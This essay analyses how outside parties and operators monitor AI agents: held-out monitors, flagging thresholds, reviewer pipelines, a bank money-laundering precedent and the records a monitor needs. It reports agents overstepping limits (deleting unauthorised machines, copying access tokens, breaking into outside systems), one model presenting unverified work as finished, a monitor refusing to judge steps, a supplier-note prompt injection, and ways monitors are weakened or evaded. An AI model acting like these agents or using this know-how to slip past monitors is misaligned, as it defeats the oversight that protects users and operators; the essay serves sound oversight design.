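An operator that wants to train against one monitor can keep another in reserve and use it only to check the result. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the general point that a developer's ability to measure alignment later depends on what it doesn't train on. If a held-out monitor in the opening example catches half of the 40 remaining violations, it raises 20 flags where the usual monitor raises none, and the operator learns that its training hid some of the misconduct.

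This works only if the two monitors don't share most of their blind spots. An operator could check for this by training an agent against one monitor, then measuring how much misconduct falls and how much worse the other monitor gets at catching what is left.

A held-out monitor also becomes a less reliable check the more often the operator tests against it. Suppose an agent that still misbehaves has a 5% chance of getting past the monitor. The operator submits a version, learns that it failed, changes something and tries again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one misbehaving version passes is about 40% after ten attempts.

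| Versions submitted | Chance that at least one misbehaving version passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The operator needn't be trying to cheat. It may believe that each change is an improvement, and some may be. Detailed feedback makes the problem worse, since an operator that learns which transcripts the monitor flagged can adapt much faster than one that learns only whether the agent passed. Measurements of monitorability could have the same problem. OpenAI evaluates how monitorable its models are during training as well as before deployment, and if it adjusted training whenever the score fell, the score would gradually become a training target.

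An operator that owns the held-out monitor can promise to use it sparingly, but a team with a deadline will be tempted to run it again. An outside party could enforce the limit by accepting only finished versions of the agent and returning a pass or a fail. It could also count the submissions and publish the count with the result, so that readers can tell a pass on the first attempt from one on the fortieth. If the monitor found something dangerous, the outside party would have to tell the operator what it was. It should then treat the monitor as no longer fully held out and prepare a replacement.

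A regulator doesn't get this protection just by choosing the monitor. If it required every bank to use the same freely downloadable model with published instructions, a bank could run the monitor privately as often as it liked before the official check. If the regulator sent every flag back to the bank for retraining the agent, the monitor would also become less effective as the agent learned to avoid its flags. To guard against this, the regulator could give the bank flags from one monitor for everyday use and keep a second for occasional audits.

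Someone also has to check what the operator did with the monitor's flags. Software can scan a training run for graders that had access to reasoning, as OpenAI's now does, but it can't determine whether an engineer rewrote a prompt to fix a problem or only to stop the monitor from flagging it. Telling the difference requires a record of each change and the reason for it. Apollo Research, one of the organisations assessing OpenAI, may see such records. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months testing claims, including claims about whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI has agreed to provide records of training interventions and the behaviours that its monitors flagged. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would make such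 scrutiny routine. Outside experts would review how training methods affect monitorability, perhaps every six months, and run their own experiments.

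## Setting the flagging threshold and the false-alarm budget

An operator that chooses a good monitor and never trains its agent against it can still miss most of the misconduct if it sets the flagging threshold too high. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept to catch one more real case. That number depends on who is burdened by the false alarms and who is harmed by the misses.

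### The costs behind a threshold

Suppose the operator can convert the monitor's scores into probabilities, so that each transcript has a known probability *p* of containing misconduct. A false alarm costs C_FP, which is mostly reviewers' time. A miss costs C_FN, the harm that a flag would have prevented. Flagging a transcript has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

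*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false alarm costs $50 and a miss costs $100,000, the threshold is 50 ÷ 100,050, or about 0.05%. It is this low because 2,000 reviews at $50 each cost as much as one miss, so it is worth reviewing up to about 2,000 transcripts to find one real case.

If the operator bears only a share *s* of the cost of a miss, and customers or other outsiders bear the rest, the threshold that minimises the operator's own costs is C_FP / (C_FP + *s* × C_FN).

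| Operator's share of the cost of a miss | Threshold that suits the operator | Most transcripts it would open per real case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05% | about 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.5% | about 200 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 33% | 3 |

An operator that bears 1% of the harm and enters only its own expected losses into the formula would set a threshold of 4.8%, which is almost a hundred times too high for everyone else.

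The formula's inputs are rough. Misconduct ranges from a misleading email to a leaked database, so a single threshold for every kind will be too high for some and too low for others. A higher threshold is also justified for a monitor that reads transcripts after the agent has acted, since its flags prevent less harm. Someone also has to convert the monitor's scores into probabilities, because a score of 80 out of 100 doesn't mean an 80% chance of misconduct. That requires cases with known answers, and real cases of misconduct are scarce.

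### Ten million transcripts

When misconduct is rare, even a good monitor can flag far more harmless transcripts than real cases. A monitor might read 10 million transcripts a month, 100 of which contain misconduct. If it catches 80% of the misconduct and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 80 real cases and about 10,000 harmless transcripts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is genuine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a false-positive rate of 1% produces one expected false alarm in 100 harmless actions and 10,000 in a million.

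At 15 minutes each, those 10,080 flags take 2,520 hours to review, roughly a month's work for 16 people. Fifteen minutes may be far too little for a long task. If each flag took 90 minutes, reviewing them all in a month would take about 95 people. At the same hourly rate, each false alarm would cost $300 instead of $50, which would raise the threshold that minimises total costs from 0.05% to 0.3%.

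Most operators would decide how many reviewers to employ before doing any of this arithmetic. The number of false alarms those reviewers can handle is the operator's false-positive budget. Two reviewers who each work 160 hours a month can review 1,280 flagged transcripts a month at 15 minutes each. If the operator won't hire more, it has to raise the threshold until only about 1,280 transcripts a month pass it. The operator then sets the threshold by the size of its team, without considering how much harm a miss would do.

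How much a higher threshold hurts depends on where the real cases fall in the monitor's ranking. Suppose the 10 million transcripts divide as follows:

| Estimated probability of misconduct | Transcripts | Real cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.8% | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.05% to 4.8% | 9,680 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Below 0.05% | 9,989,920 | 20 | 0.0002% |

An operator that bears 1% of the harm flags only the transcripts in the top row. This cuts false alarms from about 10,000 to 360 and saves $482,000 in reviews. The operator bears $40,000 of the harm from the 40 extra misses, and outsiders bear the other $3.96 million. The catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, whereas picking the most lenient of five monitors in the earlier example lowered it by only six percentage points. The figures in the table are invented, and the catch rate would fall much less with a monitor that put nearly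 all the real cases in the top row. But even if the regulator had chosen this monitor carefully, the operator would still have halved its catch rate by raising the flagging threshold.

Anthropic ran an even larger search after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the first stage flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Those would have taken 2.3 million hours for people to read at 15 minutes each, so Claude did the second stage. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Because the search was deliberately broad and done after the fact, it flagged far more transcripts per incident than an everyday monitor should.

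Lowering the threshold also can't catch a case that the monitor rates as harmless. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on these incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

### How low current monitors can keep false alarms

SHADE-Arena is a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent also pursues a secret harmful goal. According to Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, the best monitor tested on it in 2025 would have had to flag more than one in five harmless actions to catch most sabotage.

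A more recent test shows that strong models can still be hard to tune. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to score individual steps of SHADE-Arena tasks without showing it the agent's reasoning. Depending on the agent, between 0.9% and 3.1% of harmless steps either got the maximum score of 100 or ran into a block. No threshold can separate steps that all score 100, so two of the agents, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron-3 Ultra, had no setting with a false-positive rate as low as 1%. Nemotron-3 Ultra had none at 2% either. An operator with a false-positive budget of 0.1% would need a finer scale or a second monitor to sort the top scores.

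Claude Opus 5.5 had a different problem in the same test: it refused to judge many of the steps. If refusals counted as "not flagged", it did no better than chance at separating harmful steps from harmless ones. Excluding refusals would have left fewer than half of the Qwen agent's harmful steps to judge it on. An operator using such a monitor has to decide how to handle refusals, and treating them as harmless would let many harmful steps through.

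A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without its unit, such as a whole transcript or a single turn. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that SHADE-Arena's designers calibrated its usual threshold, a score of 80 for the whole transcript, to a false-positive rate of 1%. A successful attempt at a main task takes about 25 turns. If a monitor instead scored each turn separately, with a 1% false-positive rate per turn and independent errors, it would flag 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, of harmless transcripts at least once. Two vendors could therefore both advertise a 1% rate while one sends reviewers more than twenty times as many harmless transcripts as the other.

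### Filters and reviewers as further thresholds

A flagged transcript may have to pass several more filters before anyone acts on it, and those filters can discard one that the monitor flagged correctly. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about monitors that read transcripts after the fact. It notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer.

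Anthropic described its own filters in February 2026. A supervisor running on Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 10,000 cases a week in internal coding work. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed common kinds of false positive, and another tool summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks designed to be subtle, and did better on three smaller sets. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not evaluated the Sonnet filter.

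*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's flags later in the year at roughly 100,000 a week, of which people reviewed about 50. The February and later counts may not cover the same activity, but on these figures flags rose tenfold while the number of transcripts people read rose by a factor of two and a half. Reading all 100,000 at 15 minutes each would take more than 600 full-time reviewers, so some automatic filtering is unavoidable. If people chose 50 transcripts at random, any given real case would have a one in 2,000 chance of being read. Catching real cases therefore depends almost entirely on how well the filter and the summaries pick out the right 50, which is the part of the process with the least published evidence.

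The overall catch rate is the product of the rates at each stage. In this example only the 91% comes from Anthropic, and the other rates are invented:

| Stage | Share of real cases that get through | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the transcript | 91% | 91% |
| Filter keeps it | 80% | 73% |
| A person chooses to read it | 50% | 36% |
| The reader recognises the misconduct | 80% | 29% |

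Together, the later stages reduce a 91% catch rate to 29%, though none seems especially strict on its own. An operator could lower the monitor's threshold to satisfy a regulator, then tighten the filter by the same amount, and its reviewers would see no more misconduct than before.

Human reviewers have thresholds too, and they find some misconduct difficult to recognise. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, gave 25 people complete records of research projects, some of which a human expert had secretly sabotaged. The auditors had 90 minutes of working time per record, could use AI tools and run experiments, and rated how likely sabotage was. If projects rated 54% or higher were flagged, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotage and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest work. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised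 the share of sabotage caught to 82% and the share of honest work wrongly flagged to 73%.

The best AI auditors did somewhat better in that study. Given one sabotaged and one honest record, GPT-6 Astra would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the human auditors, although the difference could be due to chance. These cases were unusually hard because an expert had designed the sabotage to escape notice. An agent that deletes a database is much easier to recognise. But when the sabotage is subtle, a person who reviews a flagged record may catch it only about half the time.

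Reviewers may also become less careful when nearly every flag is false. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually asks its user to approve commands not on an allowed list. Anthropic reported in February that these human checks seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because so few checks turn up anything malicious. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a lower threshold can backfire. If reviewers had recognised 90% of genuine cases among 438 flags but only 60% among 10,000, they would have missed some of the extra cases that the monitor caught.

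GovAI makes five recommendations that would let outsiders judge the whole process. Companies should:

- report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
- report what fraction of planted attacks reach human review;
- report what fraction of those attacks the reviewers then escalate;
- report how long it takes to detect an attack;
- make planted attacks resemble the real attacks they stand in for.

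Multiplying the second and third figures gives the catch rate of the monitor, filters and reviewers together, which is far more useful than the monitor's rate alone. A disclosure rule would also need the number of false alarms, which isn't on the list, because a high catch rate in a test means little if the same threshold would produce more false alarms than the operator can handle in ordinary use. The planted attacks also have to reach reviewers mixed in with the normal flow of flags. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of test, which compares what reviewers catch under their usual workload with an answer established in advance.

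### How banks tune their own alerts

Banks have monitored for money laundering for decades, and they offer a fairly close precedent for an operator that tunes its own monitor. American banks run software that flags signs of money laundering, and investigators decide which alerts justify a suspicious activity report to the government. Each bank chooses its own thresholds, subject to a supervisor's oversight. The bank pays the investigators, while most of the harm from an undetected criminal falls on other people.

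U.S. Bank handled this badly. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, the bank configured its software to produce a set number of alerts each month and capped alerts from the six rules that generated the most. It had about 30 investigators while holding more than $340 billion in assets. An employee's notes described the number of alerts they worked as "based solely on staffing levels".

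The bank also had evidence that its thresholds were too high. For several years, its investigators examined a sample of the transactions just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the sampled transactions over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

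At a well-chosen threshold, a case just below the line should fall just short of being worth investigating, so the share of real cases there should be close to C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). The 50% share makes sense only if missing a suspicious transaction is no worse than investigating a harmless one. A suspicious activity report isn't proof of a crime, so the true share of crimes was probably lower, but it would have to be far lower to justify the limit.

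Operators of AI agents could use the same test, and it would quickly expose a very lax threshold, which is where it is most needed. If the threshold is 4.8%, about 4 or 5 of every 100 transcripts just below it should contain misconduct, and a reviewer could find that out in a few days. Confirming that a threshold is as low as 0.05% would take thousands of transcripts. The test also depends on reviewers who can recognise misconduct.

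The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised the bank, warned it several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, but the problem continued for years. FinCEN found that the bank took steps to avoid disclosing the caps. The supervisor had also recommended independent validation of the software, but the bank relied on the employee who managed the software. A later review of limited periods found that suppressed alerts had kept the bank from reporting more than $318 million in suspicious activity. CM Trade Law's *U.S. Bank Assessed $185 Million Penalty for Violating Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) describes the resulting fine, which also covered other violations. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. One enforcement case is weak evidence of how most banks behave, but it shows that an operator can hide a bad threshold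 from a supervisor who is already asking about it.

New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, proposed barring banks from altering their monitoring to avoid or minimise filing suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the staff to review the alerts. The final 2016 rule, *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* (Part 504), dropped that ban. It instead requires a bank that identifies a part of its system in need of material improvement to document the problem and its plans to fix it, and to keep the documents available for inspection.

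Neither version set a numerical threshold. The final rule requires the bank to design thresholds to detect potential money laundering, explain them in writing, test the system before and after it goes live, and keep analysing whether the thresholds still make sense. The bank must also provide adequate funding and qualified staff, and each year its board or a senior officer must confirm that it complies. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), attributes some of the softer language, such as the "reasonably designed" standard for programmes, to industry comments. CRISIL, an analytics company, also noted that the final rule was more lenient about tuning systems to manage the number of alerts.

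The dropped clause would have been difficult to enforce because it depended on the bank's reason for a change. A bank makes the same adjustment to the software whether it raises a threshold to remove useless alerts or to avoid hiring. The final rule kept the documentation requirement, which at least gives an inspector something to check. Alert caps remained risky for banks even after New York dropped the clause, since FinCEN penalised U.S. Bank for its caps under federal law less than two years later.

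### Who should set the threshold

Leaving the threshold to the operator works well when the operator bears most of the harm. It knows what a false alarm costs, and it can adjust the setting the same day if an update to the agent causes too many. Where outsiders bear the harm, a government could let the operator keep setting the threshold and use fines to raise its share of the cost. But most misses are never discovered. If the operator bears $1,000 of a $100,000 loss and only one miss in ten is discovered, the fine for each discovered miss would have to be $990,000 for the operator to bear the full loss on average. Fines that large may be impractical for small operators.

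A regulator could instead fix the threshold, for instance by requiring a flag for every score of 60 or more. This rule would be easy to check but almost useless, because scores mean different things on different monitors. GPT-6.1 Sol gave many harmless steps a score of 100, while another monitor might rarely go above 50. A vendor could halve every score its monitor produces and still comply, while flagging far fewer steps. Each new version of a monitor could also shift the scale, even if the vendor isn't trying to evade the rule.

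A minimum catch rate on planted cases seems better than a fixed score, because the operator can choose how to reach it. An operator that must catch 80% can lower its threshold and pay for the extra reviews, or find a monitor that catches 80% with fewer false alarms. This gives it a financial reason to improve the monitor, which a fixed score would not. The regulator should measure the catch rate after the filters and human review. Otherwise, the operator could pass by flagging almost everything and reading almost none of it. The regulator should also set a separate minimum for each kind of misconduct.

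The test needs enough cases to be reliable. If the required catch rate is 80%, a monitor that truly catches 75% would pass about 25% of the time with 50 planted cases and about 6% of the time with 200. The results also go out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators examine how flags reach reviewers and how quickly, but warns that their findings can age quickly because developers keep changing their monitoring.

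The operator and an outside party could also agree on a budget, such as reviewing 10,000 flags for every 10 million transcripts, starting with the most suspicious. This makes the cost predictable. The budget should scale with traffic so that the share of transcripts reviewed doesn't fall as the agents do more work. A budget is uncomfortably similar to U.S. Bank's caps, though, and its value depends on what the operator does when there are more serious flags than it allows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an operator whose reviewers are over capacity slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Under such a rule, an operator that underfunds review loses some use of its agents, whereas under its caps U.S. Bank only investigated less.

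An objection to every arrangement that gives an outsider a say is that someone who doesn't pay for false alarms will demand too many. The formula supports this objection, because an outsider whose C_FP is zero would set the threshold at zero and want the operator to review all 10 million transcripts. A less extreme outsider might insist on a 90% catch rate even if this raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The table compares that choice with the two earlier ones, using the same costs of $50 and $100,000.

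| Who sets the threshold | Catch rate | False alarms | Cost of false alarms | Harm from misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator that bears 1% of the harm | 40% | 360 | $18,000 | $6 million | $6.0 million |
| Party that counts every cost | 80% | 10,000 | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Outsider that pays for no false alarms | 90% | 100,000 | $5 million | $1 million | $6.0 million |

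In this example, the outsider's strict threshold wastes as much as the operator's lenient one. The result in the last row would be even worse if reviewers got tired and overlooked some of the extra cases. The objection is weaker if the outsider has to read the flags, because a regulator with a small staff would quickly learn how much work 100,000 false alarms create.

Charging the outside party for extra reviews would discourage it from ordering too many. The operator could pay for reviews up to the agreed budget, and the outside party could order more at $50 each. If the outside party cared about the full $100,000 of harm, it would then order a review only when the chance of misconduct was above roughly 0.05%, which is where the threshold should be. The price would need checking, because an operator that wanted fewer reviews could exaggerate what they cost. And if the operator's own staff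 carried out the extra reviews, they could still dismiss whatever they found.

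## What an outside monitor must see, and what that costs

An outside party could choose a capable monitor and a sensible threshold and still get poor verdicts, because the monitor may lack information about what the agent was allowed to do. For example, deleting a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) is routine if the user asked for it and company policy permits it, but alarming if the machine belongs to another team. A monitor inside the company can often look up these facts, while an outside monitor has only the information someone sends it.

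### One deletion, judged three ways

OpenAI describes a real case in its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models. A user authorised an agent to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

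How suspicious this looks depends on how much of the record a monitor has.

| What the monitor sees | What it can tell | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The command to wipe machine 5 | An agent is wiping a machine | Uncertain |
| The full transcript | The user named machines 1 to 3, and the agent substituted others | Flag |
| The transcript and the authorisation record | Who owns machine 5 and who may wipe it | Depends on the record |

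The authorisation record can change the verdict in either direction. If it showed that the IT department had renamed machines 1 to 3 as 5 to 7 that morning, the agent would have wiped the machines the user meant, though it should still have asked first. If instead the user had asked for machine 5 by name, but it belonged to another team, the problem would appear only in the record and not in the transcript.

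Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, built on a Claude model, that approves or blocks the coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. A version that saw only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. Anthropic therefore gave the classifier the user's messages as well.

Even then, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as permitted. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has asked for tidier code changes but may not have agreed to overwrite the project's history. An outside monitor would face the same difficulty with less information about how people at the company talk.

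*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents while they run, builds this dependence on context into its rules. A system that follows it blocks an action that policy permits if the action contradicts what the user asked for. The system can also permit an action that policy normally forbids. For example, it can let an agent delete database records if the user owns them and asked to clear yesterday's test data. If the context is incomplete, the system defers the decision.

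Sometimes the missing context is many steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

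Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests, with 20 people assigned to each of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
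| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers who saw more context approved fewer unsafe requests, but those with the full log took more than twice as long as those with a short description and still approved nearly a third of the unsafe requests. Results improved further when the facts were rearranged, but that could be due to chance. The study was exploratory and its reviewers were people, so it's only a rough guide to what an AI monitor would gain from more context.

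### What the monitor needs and who can withhold it

The operator holds most of the records, but not all of them.

| Record | What it adds | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their outputs | What the agent did and what happened | The operator |
| Chain of thought | Why the agent did it | The model's developer, or an operator that receives it |
| Internal documents | What company policy allows | The operator, or a single department |
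| Identity and permission records | Who gave the order and who owns the target | The operator, or the firm that runs its login system |
| The agent's version and instructions | Whether earlier tests of the monitor still apply | The developer for the version, the operator for its own instructions |

The chain of thought is probably the most valuable of these records and the hardest to get. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that read the chain of thought, alone or with everything else, did substantially better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final answers. But a monitor sometimes needs the final answer too. In tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks, the model sometimes planned in its chain of thought to be open about the failure, then presented unverified work as finished in its final answer.

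A monitor that approves actions may do better without the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from its classifier's input so that the agent can't argue that the user implicitly approved something. It also removes tool outputs, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. With both removed, however, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that name in a list or invented it.

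These results are compatible because OpenAI tested whether a monitor could work out what a model was trying to do, while Anthropic's classifier decides whether the user approved an action. Anthropic describes the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. A regulator might therefore need to designate two monitors, one that reads the model's reasoning and one that never does, and would have to request different records for each.

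Some context exists only because the operator writes it down. By default, Anthropic's classifier treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that a company has to list its other trusted repositories, storage and web domains, or the classifier may block routine internal work. The list can also make the monitor too lenient. If an operator listed a public file-sharing site as trusted, the classifier would probably stop blocking uploads there. A regulator would want to see the list and every change to it.

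An operator has less reason to withhold records if missing evidence stops its agent. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. In the configuration they tested, the system blocks an action if the verdict is violation or unknown. If an operator withheld the ownership record for machine 5, its agent therefore couldn't wipe the machine. An "unknown" verdict from a monitor that reads transcripts the next day would come too late to block the action, and someone would have to press the operator for the missing record.

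### Where the monitor sits

Where a monitor sits in the company's systems determines which of these records it receives without a special request and which team can change what it sees.

| Place | What reaches the monitor | What it misses | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Requests and tool calls before they run | Actions the software exempts | Engineers who run the agent |
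| The edge of the sandbox | Requests to leave the sandbox | Everything the agent does inside it | Engineers or the security team |
| The model provider's servers | Text sent to and from the model, including its reasoning | Effects nobody reports back to the model | The model's developer |
| The company's network and cloud accounts | Actual connections, deletions and account names | The user's request and the agent's reasoning | The security team |
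| Stored logs | Whole tasks, as far as the logs record them | The chance to stop an action | Compliance or audit staff |

A sandbox is a restricted area in which an agent can work without reaching the rest of the computer or the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that checks requests by the coding agent Codex to act outside its sandbox. The reviewer gets the exact request and a compact transcript with user messages, tool calls and tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden chain of thought. It can occasionally look up missing facts itself, which a monitor on another company's servers could do only if the operator gave it access.

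The reviewer never sees most of what the agent does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. The reviewer's coverage, the share of agent activity that reaches it, was therefore 7.2%. Such low coverage is reasonable if the sandbox is secure and contains nothing valuable. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer isn't meant to protect against a scheming model, which could act inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look benign.

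The team that owns the sandbox can reduce what the monitor reviews without changing the monitor itself. OpenAI sensibly advises customers with too many reviews to add narrow exemptions for safe, routine work, but people don't always keep them narrow. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had exempted every command beginning with "python", which can run code that does almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's auto mode suspends exemptions like this while it is on. An outside party that designates a monitor would need similar authority over exemptions, or at least a list of them.

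A monitor can also miss what the user asked for when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives the instruction as though it came from the user, so a monitor attached only to that agent would treat everything as authorised by the user. Anthropic runs its classifier at the moment of delegation, while it can still distinguish the agent's choice from the user's request. If the two agents belong to different companies, both companies' monitors may lack the original request.

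A monitor inside the agent's software can also easily collect facts about the agent's surroundings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week test in which Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in real coding work. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved changes. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic, but on a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed. An outside monitor could use the same facts, but the operator would have to collect and send them with every action.

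### Costs that any monitor incurs

Reading takes computing power, whoever supplies the monitor. AI companies measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. A monitor that reads the transcript once, at the end, processes 100,000 tokens. If it instead rereads the whole record at every step, it processes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,000 × 5,050 = 5,050,000 tokens,

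or about 50 times as many. Doubling the length of the task would roughly quadruple this figure.

Model providers reduce the cost by caching, which means storing and reusing the computation for text the model has already processed. The last row below assumes that cached text costs a tenth as much as new text.

| How the monitor reads | Tokens processed | Cost, in tokens at full price |
|---|---|---|
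| Once, at the end | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The whole record after every tenth step | 550,000 | 550,000 |
| The whole record at every step, no cache | 5,050,000 | 5,050,000 |
| The whole record at every step, with a cache | 5,050,000 | 595,000 |

An outside supplier can keep its own cache, so caching gives the operator's monitor little advantage. Checking actions in two stages also saves computation. Anthropic's classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about actions that the quick check would block. The second stage reads the same text with a different final instruction, so it can reuse nearly all of the first stage's work. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overstepping actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

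In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on most of its subscription plans for the classifier's tokens. A company that sells the agent can absorb this cost to make the agent more attractive. An independent supplier has no agent sales to cover it, so its monitor may look expensive even if it uses no more computing power.

Most of the delay also comes from monitoring itself, not from using an outside monitor. If each check takes two seconds, checking all 100 steps before they run adds 200 seconds to the task. Checking only the 7% or so that leave a sandbox adds about 14 seconds. Sending each check to an outside server might add another fifth of a second, or 20 seconds if the monitor checks every step. An extra 20 seconds would annoy a user waiting for an answer, but it hardly matters for a job that runs overnight.

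Outages are a more serious concern. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During those minutes the operator can either halt its agents or let them run unmonitored. A monitor run by the operator can fail too, but the operator's engineers can start repairing it at once. When OpenAI's reviewer for Codex times out, the agent receives a message that the timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether an agent may proceed after a timeout, since an operator whose agents could proceed might not hurry to fix a slow connection.

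### Costs that an outside supplier adds

Any monitor has to be connected to the agent, but an outside one also has to work with systems its supplier didn't build. The operator's engineers must export the agent's records, convert them to the supplier's format and repair the connection whenever either side changes its software. This work might occupy a small team at a large developer, and it could cost a clinic with one scheduling agent more than the agent itself.

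The time spent on human review can also double. Having an outside team reread the 438 flags from the invented month would add about 110 hours of work. Its reviewers don't know the company, so they will have questions. If they ask about one flag in four and each question takes an employee 20 minutes to answer, the operator spends about 37 more hours. The outside team could avoid most of this work by reading only a random sample of the flags that the operator dismissed.

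An outside party might also want its own people to approve risky actions before they run, but this is poor value if they approve requests with as little scrutiny as everyone else. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Two such reviewers would stop only about 25% of these commands, even if their mistakes were independent. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of them. These results come from Anthropic, which was promoting the classifier. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

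The largest additional drawback is the risk of sending sensitive records outside the company. In another incident that OpenAI reports, an agent searched hidden files for saved credentials and copied a file of access tokens to a different machine. A monitor should see this, but a word-for-word transcript might contain the tokens, and anyone who stole the transcript could use them. An outside supplier that served 50 operators would hold such records for all of them, which would make it an attractive target.

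Transcripts also contain information about people who never agreed to share it, which is why the bank in the earlier example withheld its agent's chain of thought. Some companies buy AI services only on terms that forbid the provider from keeping their data. A monitor bound by those terms may have to judge each request separately and so miss a series of harmless-looking requests that add up to something dangerous.

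The work an AI developer's coding agents do may itself be a trade secret. They write training software and run unpublished experiments, and a competitor could learn from a few weeks of transcripts which methods work. Developers gave a few human evaluators access to sensitive material in 2026, but an outside monitor that reads everything would need permanent access.

### Rival developers as monitors

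Confidentiality is hardest to protect when the best available monitor belongs to a competitor. Several AI safety researchers have nevertheless proposed that developers monitor one another, so that an agent and its monitor are less likely to share blind spots. For example, Anthropic could use Claude for its own work and have OpenAI's or Google's models watch for catastrophic actions.

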